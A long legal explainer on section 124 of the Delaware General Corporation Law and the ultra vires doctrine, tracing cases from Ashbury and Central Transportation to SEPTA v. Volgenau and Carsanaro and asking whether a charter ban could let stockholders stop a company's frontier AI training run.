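# Ultra vires suits under section 124 of the Delaware General Corporation Law, and whether one could stop frontier AI training

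## Corporate purposes, corporate powers and the old ultra vires rule

Ultra vires is Latin for "beyond the powers", and in corporate law it describes an act that the corporation had no legal power to do. Courts in Britain and the United States once treated ultra vires contracts as binding on neither party. Delaware gave up most of this rule in 1967, when it enacted section 124 of the General Corporation Law (8 Del. C. § 124). Under that section, lack of power alone does not invalidate a corporation's act, and it can be raised in only three kinds of lawsuit. One of those suits might in principle stop a Delaware company from training the most advanced AI models, if the company's certificate of incorporation forbade it. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on such a prohibition, so claims about how the section applies to AI companies are inferences from the statute and from older disputes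 over matters such as railways and mergers.

About two-thirds of publicly traded U.S. companies and more than 60% of the Fortune 500 are Delaware corporations, according to Open Casebook's teaching text *The Delaware General Corporation Law*. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its stockholders, wherever the company has its offices. If an AI developer is incorporated in Delaware but has its staff in San Francisco and its computers in Texas, Delaware law therefore determines what its founding document allows, while other states' laws and federal law govern most of its dealings with outsiders.

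Frontier training means training the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers often define these models by the amount of computation used to train them, which a developer can estimate before training starts. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general model trained on broad data) trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications.

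A ban on frontier training would be harder to drop from a company's founding document than from a voluntary policy, which a developer can rewrite whenever it likes. In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and a protest statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the company for this that November. Changing the founding document takes a formal amendment and a filing with the state, and a breach of it can give someone grounds to sue.

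### Charter, purpose and power

A Delaware corporation is formed when its founders file a certificate of incorporation, also called the charter, with the state. (The OpenAI Charter of 2018 is a policy statement, not a charter in this sense.) The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Chapter 1 of Title 8*, the 1967 statute that rewrote the state's corporation law, defines the certificate to include later filings that amend or supplement the original. Anyone looking for a limit on a company has to read those filings too. By-laws, the corporation's lower-ranking internal rules, may not contradict the charter.

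Open Casebook compares the charter to a constitution, because it can limit both the corporation and its board, and also to a contract. The first stockholders can bargain over the charter's terms, at least in theory, and later ones buy their shares on the existing terms. Most charters are short and leave nearly everything to the statute's default rules. An exception is the charter of United Airlines' parent company, which limits foreign stockholders to 24.9% of the stock to comply with federal law on airline ownership.

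The purpose clause of a charter states the corporation's business or purposes. A corporate power is something the corporation is legally able to do, such as own land, borrow money, make a contract or sue. The statute gives every corporation a long list of these powers, which founders need not repeat in the charter. Section 121 adds further powers so far as they are "necessary or convenient" to the purposes in the charter, wording that is unchanged in the current Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*. If a charter gave baking bread as the only purpose, the corporation could plainly buy land for a bakery, but a stockholder might reasonably question the purchase of a cargo ship. Founders can also limit powers directly, since the statute permits charter provisions "creating, defining, limiting and regulating the powers of the corporation".

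A limit on a corporation's powers is different from a duty its directors owe. In managing the corporation's business, directors owe duties of care and loyalty, which roughly require them to inform themselves properly and to put the corporation's interests before their own. Section 126 of the 1967 statute, by contrast, limits power. Under it, no corporation formed under the chapter can take deposits or issue notes that circulate as money. Directors cannot overcome that limit by studying the banking market carefully, because the corporation has no power to be a bank.

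Suppose an AI company's board approves a training run that some stockholders think reckless. If the charter doesn't restrict training, the company had the power to carry out the run, and the stockholders' complaint is about the directors' judgement or loyalty. If the charter bans such runs, and the ban works as a limit on the company's power, the stockholders can argue that the company had no power to carry out the run, however carefully the board had weighed it.

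American judges have long drawn this line. In *Central Transportation Co. v. Pullman's Palace Car Co.* (1891), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that signing a contract beyond its powers was more than a mistake or a wrong on the corporation's part, because the corporation had no ability to make such a contract at all. Vice Chancellor Noble applied the distinction in *Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority v. Volgenau* (2012), a case in the Court of Chancery, the Delaware court that hears most corporate disputes and sits without a jury. A former stockholder of SRA International complained that the company's alleged controller had received different consideration in a merger, although the charter, on the stockholder's reading, promised equal payment to all common stockholders. Noble held that the stockholder could no longer attack the completed merger as beyond the company's powers,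 but could still sue the directors for breaching their duties by approving it. A single breach of a charter can thus raise both complaints, and Noble conceded that the line between them was "a fine one".

### When a charter named one business

Questions about corporate powers came up far more often when corporations had few of them. Early American legislatures created each corporation by a separate act, usually to build a canal, a turnpike or a bridge, and specified in the act what it could do. General incorporation laws, which let anyone form a corporation by filing papers, gradually replaced this system but kept many of its limits. Justice Louis Brandeis described these limits in a 1933 dissent that Open Casebook reprints. New York capped the capital of business corporations at $2 million until 1881. Charters commonly expired after 20, 30 or 50 years, and permission to incorporate for "any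 lawful purpose" was uncommon before 1875.

Legislators had imposed the limits because they feared monopoly and large pools of capital. According to Brandeis, the leading industrial states still had those fears when they later dropped the limits, but they did so because businesses could incorporate in a more permissive state, above all New Jersey, and keep operating where they were.

Britain's leading case on the effect of such limits dates from 1875. The Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company's memorandum of association, the British counterpart of a charter, listed its objects as making, selling and hiring out railway carriages and other rolling stock, and carrying on business as mechanical engineers and general contractors. The company bought a concession for a railway between Antwerp and Tournai in Belgium and contracted with a man named Riche to build the line. It later repudiated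 the contract. Riche sued, and the company pleaded that it had never had the power to make the agreement.

The judges in the court below divided evenly. Mr Justice Blackburn reasoned that a corporation can make any contract unless the legislature has taken the power away, and he saw no sign in the Companies Act 1862 that Parliament had done so. On that view the memorandum restrained the managers, but the contract could still bind the company. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Co v Riche*, the House of Lords held that Parliament had meant the memorandum to limit what the company could do, so a contract outside it was void. Lord Cairns added that the shareholders could not have ratified the contract even unanimously. A void act has no effect and nobody can cure it, whereas a voidable act stands unless someone challenges it in time, and the corporation can ratify it.

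The American counterpart concerned a lease of sleeping cars. Central Transportation was a Pennsylvania corporation, founded in 1862 to carry passengers in railway cars that it built and owned under patents. In February 1870 the state legislature extended Central's charter by 99 years and gave it the power to lease its "railway cars and other personal property" to other corporations. Eight days later Central leased practically everything it had to Pullman's Palace Car Company, which ran the same kind of business in the West. The lease covered 119 sleeping cars, contracts with sixteen railroads, the patents and the cash, for 99 years at $264,000 a year. Central also promised to stay out of the sleeping-car business for the term of the lease.

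Pullman paid the rent for about fifteen years. The companies then disagreed over whether Pullman could end the lease or reduce the rent, and Central sued for $198,000, the rent for three unpaid quarters. Pullman answered that the lease had been void from the start for lack of corporate power.

The U.S. Supreme Court agreed. It read the 1870 act as confirming only Central's ordinary business of hiring out cars, since permission to abandon that business entirely would have needed much clearer words. The Court wrote that a corporation had only the powers listed in its charter and those fairly incidental to them. It read ambiguous charters against the corporation, especially when the founders had drafted the charter themselves under a general law.

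They gave three reasons for refusing to enforce a contract outside those powers: anyone dealing with a corporation had to take notice of its legal limits, stockholders should not bear risks they had never undertaken, and, "above all", the public had an interest in keeping corporations within the powers the law had granted. Central argued that Pullman could not deny the lease after using the property for years. The court rejected this too, reasoning that if performance could make a void contract good, parties would have a stronger claim to enforcement the more they did under a forbidden contract.

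The court relied on more than the limits in Central's charter. It classed the company as a quasi-public carrier that owed the public a service and had contracted to stop providing it. It also saw strong grounds for calling the lease an unreasonable restraint of trade. It noted that an ordinary manufacturer could have sold or leased all its property to another corporation.

### A way out of a bad bargain

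In Ashbury the corporation relied on its own lack of power to get out of a contract, and in Central the other party relied on the corporation's lack of power to do the same. A treatise that Noble quotes calls the doctrine "a double-edged sword" for this reason. In both cases the point was raised by a contracting party that no longer wanted the contract, rather than by a stockholder objecting to unauthorised risks or a public official defending the limits of a charter.

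The dispute came back to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1898, this time over how much Central could recover. Courts would not enforce an ultra vires contract, but they would order a party to return what it had received or pay for it. The trial court had valued Central's property by the market price of its shares, $58 each, and awarded it $4,235,044, including interest. The Supreme Court rejected that measure because a share price reflects hopes of future business as well as the value of property. It allowed Central $727,846.50 plus interest from January 1885, made up of $710,846.50 for the cars and their equipment and $17,000 for the cash.

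Central got nothing for its railroad contracts or its patents, which had expired while Pullman held them, and nothing for the break-up of its business. The lease had 84 years left to run in 1885, and the agreed rent for those years would have totalled about $22 million if nothing in the lease's terms had cut it short. Central's lawyer had warned in the first case that Pullman would keep everything of value and hand back worthless cars.

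The justices did not claim that Pullman deserved this. They quoted Lord Mansfield's 1775 remark that an objection of illegality "sounds at all times very ill in the mouth of the defendant", and they described the outcome for Central as "a misfortune which has overtaken it". They also thought the award for the cars was generous, and held Central as much at fault as Pullman because Central knew its own charter. Two justices dissented, one because he thought the larger award was correct.

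Other courts were less strict. New York's highest court, for example, let a lessor collect rent under a void lease from a lessee who had used the property. In Britain, lawyers protected their clients by drafting long objects clauses that listed every business a company might enter. This reduced the risk to people who contracted with the company, but it also meant that the clause prohibited very little.

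### Delaware's 1967 revision

In 1967 the Delaware General Assembly repealed the state's whole corporation chapter and enacted a new one. Founders still had to state a purpose in the charter, but they could now simply write that the corporation would engage in "any lawful act or activity" open to corporations under the statute. That clause puts every lawful activity within the corporation's purposes, except where the charter expressly limits them. A lawyer who uses it does not have to guess what business the client will be in twenty years later, and a lender does not have to check a loan against a list of permitted trades.

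For corporations that kept narrower limits, section 124 removed the argument that had worked for both Ashbury and Pullman, that a contract was void because the corporation had no power to make it. Noble described the aims as predictability and confidence that an agreement would hold. The first of the three reasons the Supreme Court had given in 1891 largely lost its force, because an outsider no longer risked losing the whole bargain by failing to study the charter. The other two, the interests of stockholders and of the public, survived in the suits that section 124 still allows stockholders, the corporation itself and the state's Attorney General to bring.

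The 1967 text also allowed a corporation to go beyond the purposes in its charter during a war or other national emergency. It could do any lawful business in aid of the war or emergency if an apparently authorised government body asked it to.

Section 124 is still in the 2025 Delaware Code, but it has little application under the usual modern charter. A company whose charter adopts "any lawful act or activity" and adds no limits has the power to train an AI model of any size the law permits, so a stockholder who objects has to argue about the directors' duties instead. A training ban becomes a question of corporate power only if someone deliberately writes it into the charter, restoring a kind of limit that Delaware founders have been free to omit for nearly sixty years.

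## How section 124 keeps unauthorized acts valid

### The rule and the words after "but"

Section 124 starts with a general rule that an act beyond a corporation's power is still valid, and then makes three exceptions. If a case falls outside those exceptions, the act stands. Someone looking for a way to challenge a company could easily misread the section as a list of rights to sue.

The rule covers every "act of a corporation", and its text has no exception for acts that are large, dangerous or deliberate. Contracts and mergers are acts of a corporation, and training a model almost certainly is too. The rule also covers any "conveyance or transfer of real or personal property to or by a corporation". The words "to or by" mean that it protects both sides of a deal. If a company whose charter allowed only baking bought a cargo ship, neither the company nor the seller could reverse the sale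 by pointing to the charter.

The rule rejects only one reason for treating an unauthorized act as invalid, which is that the corporation was "without capacity or power" to do it. Every other ground for undoing an act remains. For example, a party can still escape a contract because of fraud or because the contract calls for a crime. Professor Ernest Folk based his draft of the section on the Model Business Corporation Act, a template for state legislatures. In *Carsanaro v. Bloodhound Technologies, Inc.* (2013), Vice Chancellor Laster quoted the template's 1960 commentary, under which the rule "does not affect the defense of illegality".

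The rule also doesn't give the corporation the power it lacked. After buying its ship, the baking company would still have no power to run a shipping line, and a stockholder could sue to block the next purchase.

The words after "but" list three proceedings in which someone may still assert the lack of power. A stockholder may sue the corporation for an injunction, a court order to stop an act. The corporation, or someone suing on its behalf, may claim damages from officers or directors for an unauthorised act. The Attorney General may sue to dissolve the corporation or to stop its unauthorised business. The list does not include customers, competitors or worried members of the public, or a stockholder who wants a court to declare a finished act void. The stockholder's suit is for an order against "the doing" of an act, which suggests an act that is still to come or under way.

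### The sale of SRA International

Vice Chancellor Noble's 2012 ruling in *SEPTA v. Volgenau* depended on that gap in the list. The plaintiff, the Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority, had held stock in SRA International, which sold technology services mainly to the federal government. Ernst Volgenau, who had founded SRA in 1978, still controlled it through Class B shares, which carried ten votes each while Class A shares carried one. He held 21.8% of the company's equity and about 71.8% of the votes.

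SRA's charter limited how Volgenau could use that control in a sale. In a merger, holders of each class had to receive "equal per share payments or distributions". If the buyer paid in shares, the shares given to each class could differ in voting and conversion rights, but only as much as Class A and Class B already did. Volgenau later testified that the Class B stock was meant to prevent harmful takeovers, not to enrich its holders.

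In 2011 the private equity firm Providence Equity Partners agreed to buy SRA for $31.25 a share in cash. Volgenau took cash at that price for 59% of his shares. He exchanged another 4.8 million shares, worth $150 million at the deal price, for $120 million of equity in the buyer's holding company and a $30 million promissory note. The note was repayable only from the proceeds of selling certain SRA subsidiaries. SEPTA considered this package a breach of the equal-payment clause.

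SEPTA sued on 7 April 2011, after the companies had announced the deal, and asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to delay the merger during the case. Noble later recounted that SEPTA based this request on gaps in what SRA had told its stockholders, not on the charter. SEPTA withdrew the request when the defendants disclosed more, and the merger closed. SEPTA continued with a class action for the former stockholders. The fourth count of its complaint claimed that the charter made the merger invalid and that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty by approving it.

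SRA and most of its former directors argued that section 124 barred the claim that the charter made the merger invalid, because it amounted to a claim that SRA had lacked the power to merge. SEPTA was no longer seeking an injunction, was not suing on SRA's behalf, and was not the Attorney General. The defendants argued that the whole count therefore had to be dismissed, including the claim against the directors.

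Noble accepted this for the merger itself. Section 124 deemed the merger valid, and SEPTA had "lost its opportunity" to challenge SRA's capacity to enter into it. He rejected it for the directors because he read the section as protecting a corporation's acts while leaving open whether the people who caused them behaved properly. The General Assembly could have written that a director who causes a breach of the charter does not breach a duty, but it had not.

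Noble tested the defendants' argument by imagining a company that copied its directors' ordinary duties into its charter. Any breach of those duties would also breach the charter, so on the defendants' reading, stockholders could no longer sue directly for damages for such a breach. He thought the legislature could not have meant that.

He left open which duty a director breaches by approving an act that the charter forbids, but he compared such approval to making the corporation break the law, which Delaware courts usually treat as disloyalty. The distinction affects damages because a Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying for carelessness, as SRA's did, but not for disloyalty.

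In The Race to the Bottom's *Delaware Law, Voidable Transactions, and the Implications for the Duty of Loyalty*, law professor J. Robert Brown Jr. welcomed this part of the ruling. He was mainly interested in section 144 of the same statute, which then kept certain transactions from being void or voidable merely because a director had a conflict of interest. Delaware courts had also used section 144 to relax their scrutiny of the directors, which Brown thought was a plain misreading. In his view, Noble had shown that a provision about validity settles whether the transaction stands but leaves the directors' duties to the courts.

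Noble expected the surviving claim to matter little outside the sale of a company. In a sale, stockholders give up their shares and can argue that any shortfall is their own loss. When directors commit an ultra vires act at a company that stays in business, the harm usually falls on the corporation. A stockholder then has to bring a derivative suit, which is brought on the corporation's behalf, and any recovery goes to the corporation.

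### How the case ended

The claim against the directors failed a year later, on 5 August 2013, when Noble gave all the defendants summary judgment, a ruling without trial for cases in which no important fact is in dispute. SEPTA's first complaint was that Volgenau had received different kinds of consideration from everyone else. Noble found that the charter permitted this because the clause allowed payments "or" distributions, and equal amounts need not take identical forms.

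SEPTA also argued that Volgenau had received more than the public stockholders. Its expert put the fair value of an SRA share at $41 to $43, which would have made the stake Volgenau kept worth more than the $31.25 a share they got. Noble called this "a closer question". The directors could not recall specifically discussing whether the two sides of the bargain were equal, but they had believed that Volgenau was getting the same as other stockholders or less, since the note might never be repaid in full and could not gain in value.

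Noble accepted that the true value of a share might be open to dispute, but he ruled against SEPTA because it had no evidence that the directors had knowingly violated the charter or consciously disregarded a duty. He therefore never determined whether Volgenau had received more than the charter allowed. Section 124 prevented SEPTA from having the merger declared invalid, and SEPTA could not get damages because the directors had acted in good faith.

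The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment on 13 May 2014. The full court sat but issued no written opinion, according to Stark (2014), *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Extension of MFW Beyond Controller Buyouts*. Because the justices gave no reasoning on section 124, Noble's reading of it has only the authority of a Court of Chancery ruling.

### "Section 124 Unchained"

Critics attacked that reading well before the case ended. Lawrence Hamermesh, a professor at Widener's law school, responded to the 2012 ruling with "Section 124 Unchained", a post on the Widener Law blog. He had belonged since 1995 to the state bar's Corporation Law Council, which reviews Delaware's corporation law every year, and according to Widener University Delaware Law School he chaired it from 2002 to 2004.

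Hamermesh wrote that the ruling surprised him. He had always understood section 124 to cover only claims that a corporation had exceeded the powers the state gave it, and he thought of those claims in terms of corporate purpose. On that view, a company whose charter allows any lawful business plainly has mergers among its purposes. He considered whether a particular merger treats two classes of stock equally to be a question about stockholders' rights, and he did not see how ultra vires applied. He acknowledged that a transaction that breaks a charter limit could be thought of as ultra vires.

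Hamermesh's other objection was that the ruling put a great deal of settled law in doubt. In *Moran v. Household* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court first upheld the "poison pill", a device meant to make a hostile takeover prohibitively expensive by giving stockholders rights to acquire stock. The company had already issued the rights when the challengers argued that the corporation statute did not authorise them. The court rejected that argument on the merits. Hamermesh pointed out that if section 124 stops stockholders from attacking a completed act, the court could have dismissed the claim without considering the merits.

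He gave two more examples. A charter might require a supermajority vote for a merger, and someone might discover after the closing that the merger hadn't received enough votes. Or a company might issue senior stock without the consent its charter required from an existing class of stockholders. On Noble's reading, section 124 might prevent stockholders from undoing either transaction. Hamermesh valued certainty in business too, but noted that courts already had ways to protect it, such as laches, the defence that a plaintiff waited unreasonably long to sue.

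### Power and permission

Seven months after Noble's ruling, another judge of the same court declined to follow it in *Carsanaro*. The plaintiffs, five software developers who had built up Bloodhound Technologies, alleged that venture capitalists on its board had diluted their holdings through a series of stock issues, so that the five received less than $36,000 between them when the company sold for $82.5 million in 2011. They asked the court to declare void a 2002 reverse stock split and the accompanying preferred stock. The defendants cited section 124 and *SEPTA*.

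Laster distinguished between having a power and using it properly. If a charter lets directors change the by-laws only by a unanimous vote, and a bare majority changes one anyway, the new by-law may well be invalid. But every Delaware corporation has the power to adopt by-laws, so the fault lies in who acted or how they acted. Laster held that section 124 covers only acts that a corporation lacks the power to do, and that Bloodhound plainly had the power to split its stock and issue more.

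He supported this by pointing out that other parts of the 1967 revision had largely ended the old ultra vires defence, and he described section 124 as a "clean-up provision" for whatever remained. He also listed about a dozen decisions since 1967, including *Moran*, in which Delaware courts had considered the validity of by-laws, stock and other corporate acts in suits that did not fit any of the three exceptions.

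*Moran* alone would be weak evidence, because judges mostly decide the points that the parties argue, and the silence about section 124 may only mean that nobody raised it. A long run of such cases is harder to explain, and some of them reached results that fit poorly with Noble's reading. *Restoring Equity* (Bigler and Zeberkiewicz, 2014) describes several. In *Tansey v. Trade Show News Networks* (2001), the Court of Chancery indicated that a merger was void because the company had signed the merger agreement after the stockholders' vote instead of before, and one director had never signed the board's consent. In *Blades v. Wisehart* (2010), a start-up called Global Launch mishandled the paperwork for a five-for-one stock split. The court held the new shares void, which left nearly fifty minority stockholders with invalid certificates.

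Outcomes like these led the General Assembly to pass sections 204 and 205 in 2013, which let corporations ratify defective acts or ask the court to validate them. Bigler and Zeberkiewicz, whose law firm helped draft the legislation, quoted the bill's synopsis, which stated the aim of overturning decisions that acts found void for breaching the statute or a company's "organizational documents" could not be repaired. The legislature would have had much less need for these sections if section 124 had kept all such acts valid since 1967.

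The wording of section 204 also supports Laster. It defines a "defective corporate act" as one "within the power of a corporation" but void or voidable because of a "failure of authorization", which can include not complying with the charter. The General Assembly thus distinguished power from authorization and treated at least some charter breaches as failures of authorization. Morris Nichols' *Analysis of the 2018 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* reports that the General Assembly confirmed in 2018 that companies can use the section 204 procedure for any act that a Delaware corporation has the power to take.

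Laster's reading seems the better one, although he conceded that the argument he rejected was "not implausible" for someone reading section 124 in isolation. He also admitted that separating a power from the rules for using it requires a formalism more typical of the nineteenth century. Neither judge's ruling overrides the other's, so a future court could adopt either reading.

The disagreement would matter only for some charter clauses about AI. Suppose a charter allowed frontier training only if two-thirds of the stockholders approved. On Laster's reading, the company would have the power to train but would need permission to use it. Section 124 would therefore not protect a computing contract signed without that approval, and a stockholder might still ask a court to declare the contract invalid. On Noble's reading, section 124 would probably bar that request.

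A challenge could fail even where section 124 did not apply. Bigler and Zeberkiewicz cite a 2010 case, *Fletcher v. ION Geophysical*, in which the Court of Chancery let a subsidiary's note stand although the parent company had not obtained the consent its charter required. Delay can also defeat a challenge. In *Moelis*, the Delaware Supreme Court found that a stockholder had waited too long to attack provisions that were voidable rather than void, according to Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis*.

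A flat ban on frontier training probably leads to the same result under any of these views. Hamermesh tied section 124 to corporate purposes, and a ban removes one kind of business from those the company may pursue. Laster noted that a corporation can still create doubt about its own powers through charter provisions that forbid particular lines of business or acts, and he called section 124 "a helpful backstop" for such cases. He made the remark in a footnote and did not have to decide the point, but it closely describes a training ban, so the critics of *SEPTA* would also apply the validity rule to a training run that broke one.

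### A model that already exists

Suppose a company's charter bans frontier training and the company completes a run anyway. No court has dealt with such a case, but the text of section 124 is fairly clear. The company would still own the model, which is stored as files of numerical weights. It would still owe its cloud provider and its electricity supplier, and could not cite its own charter to avoid paying, whereas the Ashbury company escaped its railway contract that way in 1875. Customers who had licensed the model would keep their licences. If the company had sold the weights or moved them to a subsidiary, the charter breach would not undo the transfer.

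Deleting a trained model is much easier than undoing a completed merger, which Hamermesh mentioned is commonly compared to unscrambling eggs. An engineer could delete the model in minutes, as long as the company holds every copy. But a stockholder would have no legal ground for making the company do so, because the training run was a valid act and a ban on training does not by itself forbid keeping or selling the result.

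The charter's wording could change that. If the ban also covered deploying a frontier model, each new deployment would arguably be a further unauthorised act, and a stockholder could ask for an injunction against it. A ban that borrowed the definition in California's SB 53 would count the computing power used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the limit. The company would then own the finished model but might have no power to train it further.

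The directors would be more exposed to liability than the company. SRA's directors escaped it because they honestly believed they were complying with a clause whose application depended on the value of a private stake. A limit on the number of arithmetic operations leaves less room for honest error, since engineers estimate that number before a run begins. But a stockholder would normally have to bring a derivative suit against the directors, and would have to show that the run caused the corporation a loss, which could be hard if the model sold well.

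The timing of the lawsuit therefore matters a great deal. Hamermesh noted that Noble's ruling could help plaintiffs who sue early, since they can argue that the harm will be beyond legal remedy once the transaction closes. A stockholder trying to stop a training run could make the same argument during the run. But developers usually announce a model after they have trained it, and by then section 124 would already protect it.

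## The stockholder's suit for an injunction

Section 124 allows three suits, but only the stockholder's suit in section 124(1) lets a private investor ask a court to stop an unauthorised training run. A stockholder can also use this suit to ask a court to stop an unauthorised transfer of property.

### Who can sue, whom and when

The Delaware Code sets no minimum holding for this suit, so a person with one share can bring it. The text also does not require voting shares or a minimum period of ownership.

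Employees, users, creditors and members of the public cannot sue under section 124(1), even if a training run would eliminate their jobs or put them in danger. An employee who holds only options to buy shares cannot sue until they exercise one and become a stockholder. A company might also argue that section 124(1) covers only people whose names are in its stock records, which would exclude investors who hold shares through a broker. It could point out that section 122(18) names stockholders and "beneficial owners of stock" separately. An investor could avoid that dispute by registering some shares in their own name before suing.

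The defendant is the corporation. Before section 124 existed, companies sometimes disputed whether a stockholder could sue them over their own acts. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Elster v. American Airlines* (1954), a stockholder challenged options that the airline had issued to its executives and supervisors, calling them gifts of company assets. American argued that the claim belonged to the company, which was therefore suing itself. Vice Chancellor Bramhall disagreed because the stockholder wanted an order to stop American from issuing the stock, which made the company a real defendant. Section 124(1) expressly describes a suit against the corporation, while section 124(2) covers suits on its behalf. That contrast suggests that a stockholder who wants only an injunction doesn't have to follow the special rules for derivative suits.

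As with any preliminary injunction, the stockholder must show a reasonable probability of winning, harm that money cannot repair, and a balance of hardships that favours the order.

A stockholder can sue before a run starts or while it is under way but, on Noble's reading, not once the act is complete. Even before then, laches can bar a suit if the stockholder waits too long. Reynolds (2026) reports in *Delaware High Court Finds Investor Pact Suit Delay Fatal* that the stockholder in *Moelis*, a pension fund, sued too late to challenge a 2014 stockholder agreement at the investment bank Moelis & Company. The fund had owned its stock since November 2014 but sued only in March 2023. The Delaware Supreme Court found that the fund had everything it needed to sue in 2014, and used the three-year limit for comparable legal claims as its guide. It did not excuse the delay on the ground that nobody's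 position had changed.

Laches is a defence against claims that an act is voidable, and the *Moelis* decision widened the category of voidable acts. A plaintiff who claims that an act is void must now show that the company had no lawful way to reach the same result. According to LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026), the Court of Chancery named this test "hypothetical legal significance" in a June 2026 ruling, *Dollens v. Goosehead Insurance*. A company that breaks a training ban could usually have amended its charter first, so the breach would usually be voidable, and a stockholder who delayed suing over it would probably face a laches defence.

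### Members of nonstock corporations

Delaware has thousands of corporations, many of them nonprofits, that issue no stock and have members instead. If section 124(1) applied only to literal stockholders, those members could not sue under it.

Courts had read other parts of the statute in that literal way. In *Scattered Corp. v. Chicago Stock Exchange* (1994), the Court of Chancery refused to read "stockholder" as including members, and so held that the section on inspecting a company's books did not apply to nonstock corporations (Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher, *New Day for Nonstock Corporations*, 2011). The General Assembly reversed that result a year later, but only for that section, which suggested that the legislature had meant to exclude members from the sections it did not change.

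In 2010 the General Assembly added section 114, which applies across the statute and which Zeberkiewicz and Rohrbacher call a "translator" provision. Under the Delaware Code's *Application of chapter to nonstock corporations* (2024), references to stockholders mean members, and references to directors mean members of the governing body. Section 114 lists many exceptions, with more for nonprofits, but section 124 is not among them, so a member of a nonstock corporation can sue under section 124(1).

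That right may be of little use at some nonprofits. Fox Rothschild's *Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law Brings Clarity to Nonstock Corporations* explains that if neither the charter nor the by-laws provide for members, the people entitled to elect the governing body count as members. If a nonprofit AI developer had no such provision and its directors elected their own successors, the directors would be its only members. A director who had voted against a training run could sue under section 124(1) to stop it, but nobody outside the board could.

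These rules are current after the 2026 amendments, which took effect on 1 August 2026. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes only to sections 242, 275 and 312.

### When the company has signed a contract

A large training run usually depends on contracts for chips, computing and electricity. If a corporation performs unauthorised acts under a contract, the court may set the contract aside and forbid its performance under section 124(1). It may do so only if every party to the contract is a party to the lawsuit and the court considers the result equitable, meaning fair in the circumstances.

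If the court sets the contract aside, it may award the corporation or the other parties compensation for the loss its order causes them, but it may not award the profits they expected from performing the contract. The U.S. Supreme Court made a similar distinction in 1898, when it refused to award Central Transportation its future rent.

In a hypothetical case, a company's charter bans frontier training, but its board signs a $4 billion contract for the computing needed for a frontier run. By the time a stockholder sues, the supplier has spent $600 million on the contract. The supplier expects a profit of $500 million, so its total costs would be $3.5 billion, of which it can still avoid $2.9 billion.

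If the company simply broke the contract, ordinary damages would put the supplier where full performance would have put it. The supplier would get the $4 billion price minus the $2.9 billion it no longer had to spend, or $1.1 billion. That covers the $600 million it had already spent and its $500 million of expected profit. Section 124(1) excludes the profit, so the court could allow the supplier at most $600 million.

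The result would change if payments had already been made or if the supplier could use the equipment elsewhere. The table varies one fact at a time and assumes that the court offsets each side's losses against the other's.

| Facts when the court rules | Ordinary damages for breach | Most the court could allow under section 124(1) |
|---|---|---|
| The company has paid nothing, and the equipment has no other use | $1.1 billion to the supplier | $600 million to the supplier |
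| The supplier can reuse equipment worth $250 million | $850 million to the supplier | $350 million to the supplier |
| The company has paid $400 million in advance | $700 million to the supplier | $200 million to the supplier |
| The company has paid $900 million in advance | $200 million to the supplier | $300 million to the company |

In the last case the supplier has received more than it has spent. This is one reason for the statute to allow compensation to the corporation as well as to the other side. The amounts are ceilings because the statute lets the court award what it considers fair. A judge might award less to a supplier that had read the charter and signed anyway.

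If the supplier had turned away another customer, it could try to recover some of its lost profit by claiming the profit on that customer's business as a loss. The statute excludes only profits "to be derived from the performance of the contract", and that business would have been under a different contract. A judge might still refuse, because the award could give the supplier most of what the exclusion was meant to withhold.

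Section 124 doesn't specify who pays. The AI company would presumably compensate the supplier, so its stockholders, including the one who sued, would bear the cost through the value of their shares. That cost grows as the supplier builds, so a suit filed on the day of signing might have cost the company almost nothing.

### If the supplier is not in court

If the stockholder sues only the AI company, the court cannot set aside the computing contract, because the supplier isn't a party to the lawsuit. Whether the court could still forbid the training is less clear, and no Delaware court appears to have decided the question.

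The wording favours the stockholder. The requirement to bring in every party appears only in the sentence about contracts. The sentence before it allows an injunction against "any act" without that condition. Renting computers is also a separate act from training a model on them, so a court could forbid the frontier run and leave the company bound to pay its $4 billion. The company could then use the computers to run its existing models for customers.

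Delaware's condition concerns only the parties to the contract and only an order that sets the contract aside. Other legislatures chose a broader one. Under the *Ultra vires* section of the District of Columbia's code, a court may "enjoin or set aside the act" only if "all affected persons" are parties to the suit. The Oregon Revised Statutes (2011) use the same words. A supplier in either place could argue that a halt to training would affect it even if the contract survived, and that the court could therefore make no order unless the supplier was a party.

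The AI company would answer that the contract sentence applies whenever a corporation performs the unauthorised acts "pursuant to any contract". It would argue that training on rented computers is such an act, and that the stockholder cannot avoid the condition by leaving the contract out of the request.

It could also rely on *Elster*, where the stockholder had not sued the employees who held the options. The Delaware Court of Chancery held that the case could not proceed without them, because an order stopping American from honouring the options would take something valuable from people who had not had a hearing. The stockholder replied that the options were void, so their holders had nothing to lose. Bramhall thought this assumed the answer to the question the court had to decide. He also quoted a general rule that when a suit attacks an agreement as beyond the corporation's powers, the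 other party to the agreement belongs in the case.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Goldhar v. Rosenfeld* (1959) shows how a stockholder might try to get around this. The defendants cited *Elster* and argued that a court cannot cancel the options of people who are not before it, which Chief Justice Southerland called "obviously correct". The stockholder answered that the court could limit its order to the people who were before it. A stockholder in a training case would make a similar argument by asking for an order against only the training run.

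*Elster* concerned an order that would have stopped the company from delivering stock it had promised to option holders. A computing supplier is usually owed money, and an order against training would not stop the company from paying it. If the price is fixed, a court could therefore probably forbid the training even if the supplier is not a party to the suit. The case for doing so is weaker if the supplier charges by the hour of use, and weaker still if the contract obliges the company to train a particular model for the supplier, because the training would then be performance of the contract.

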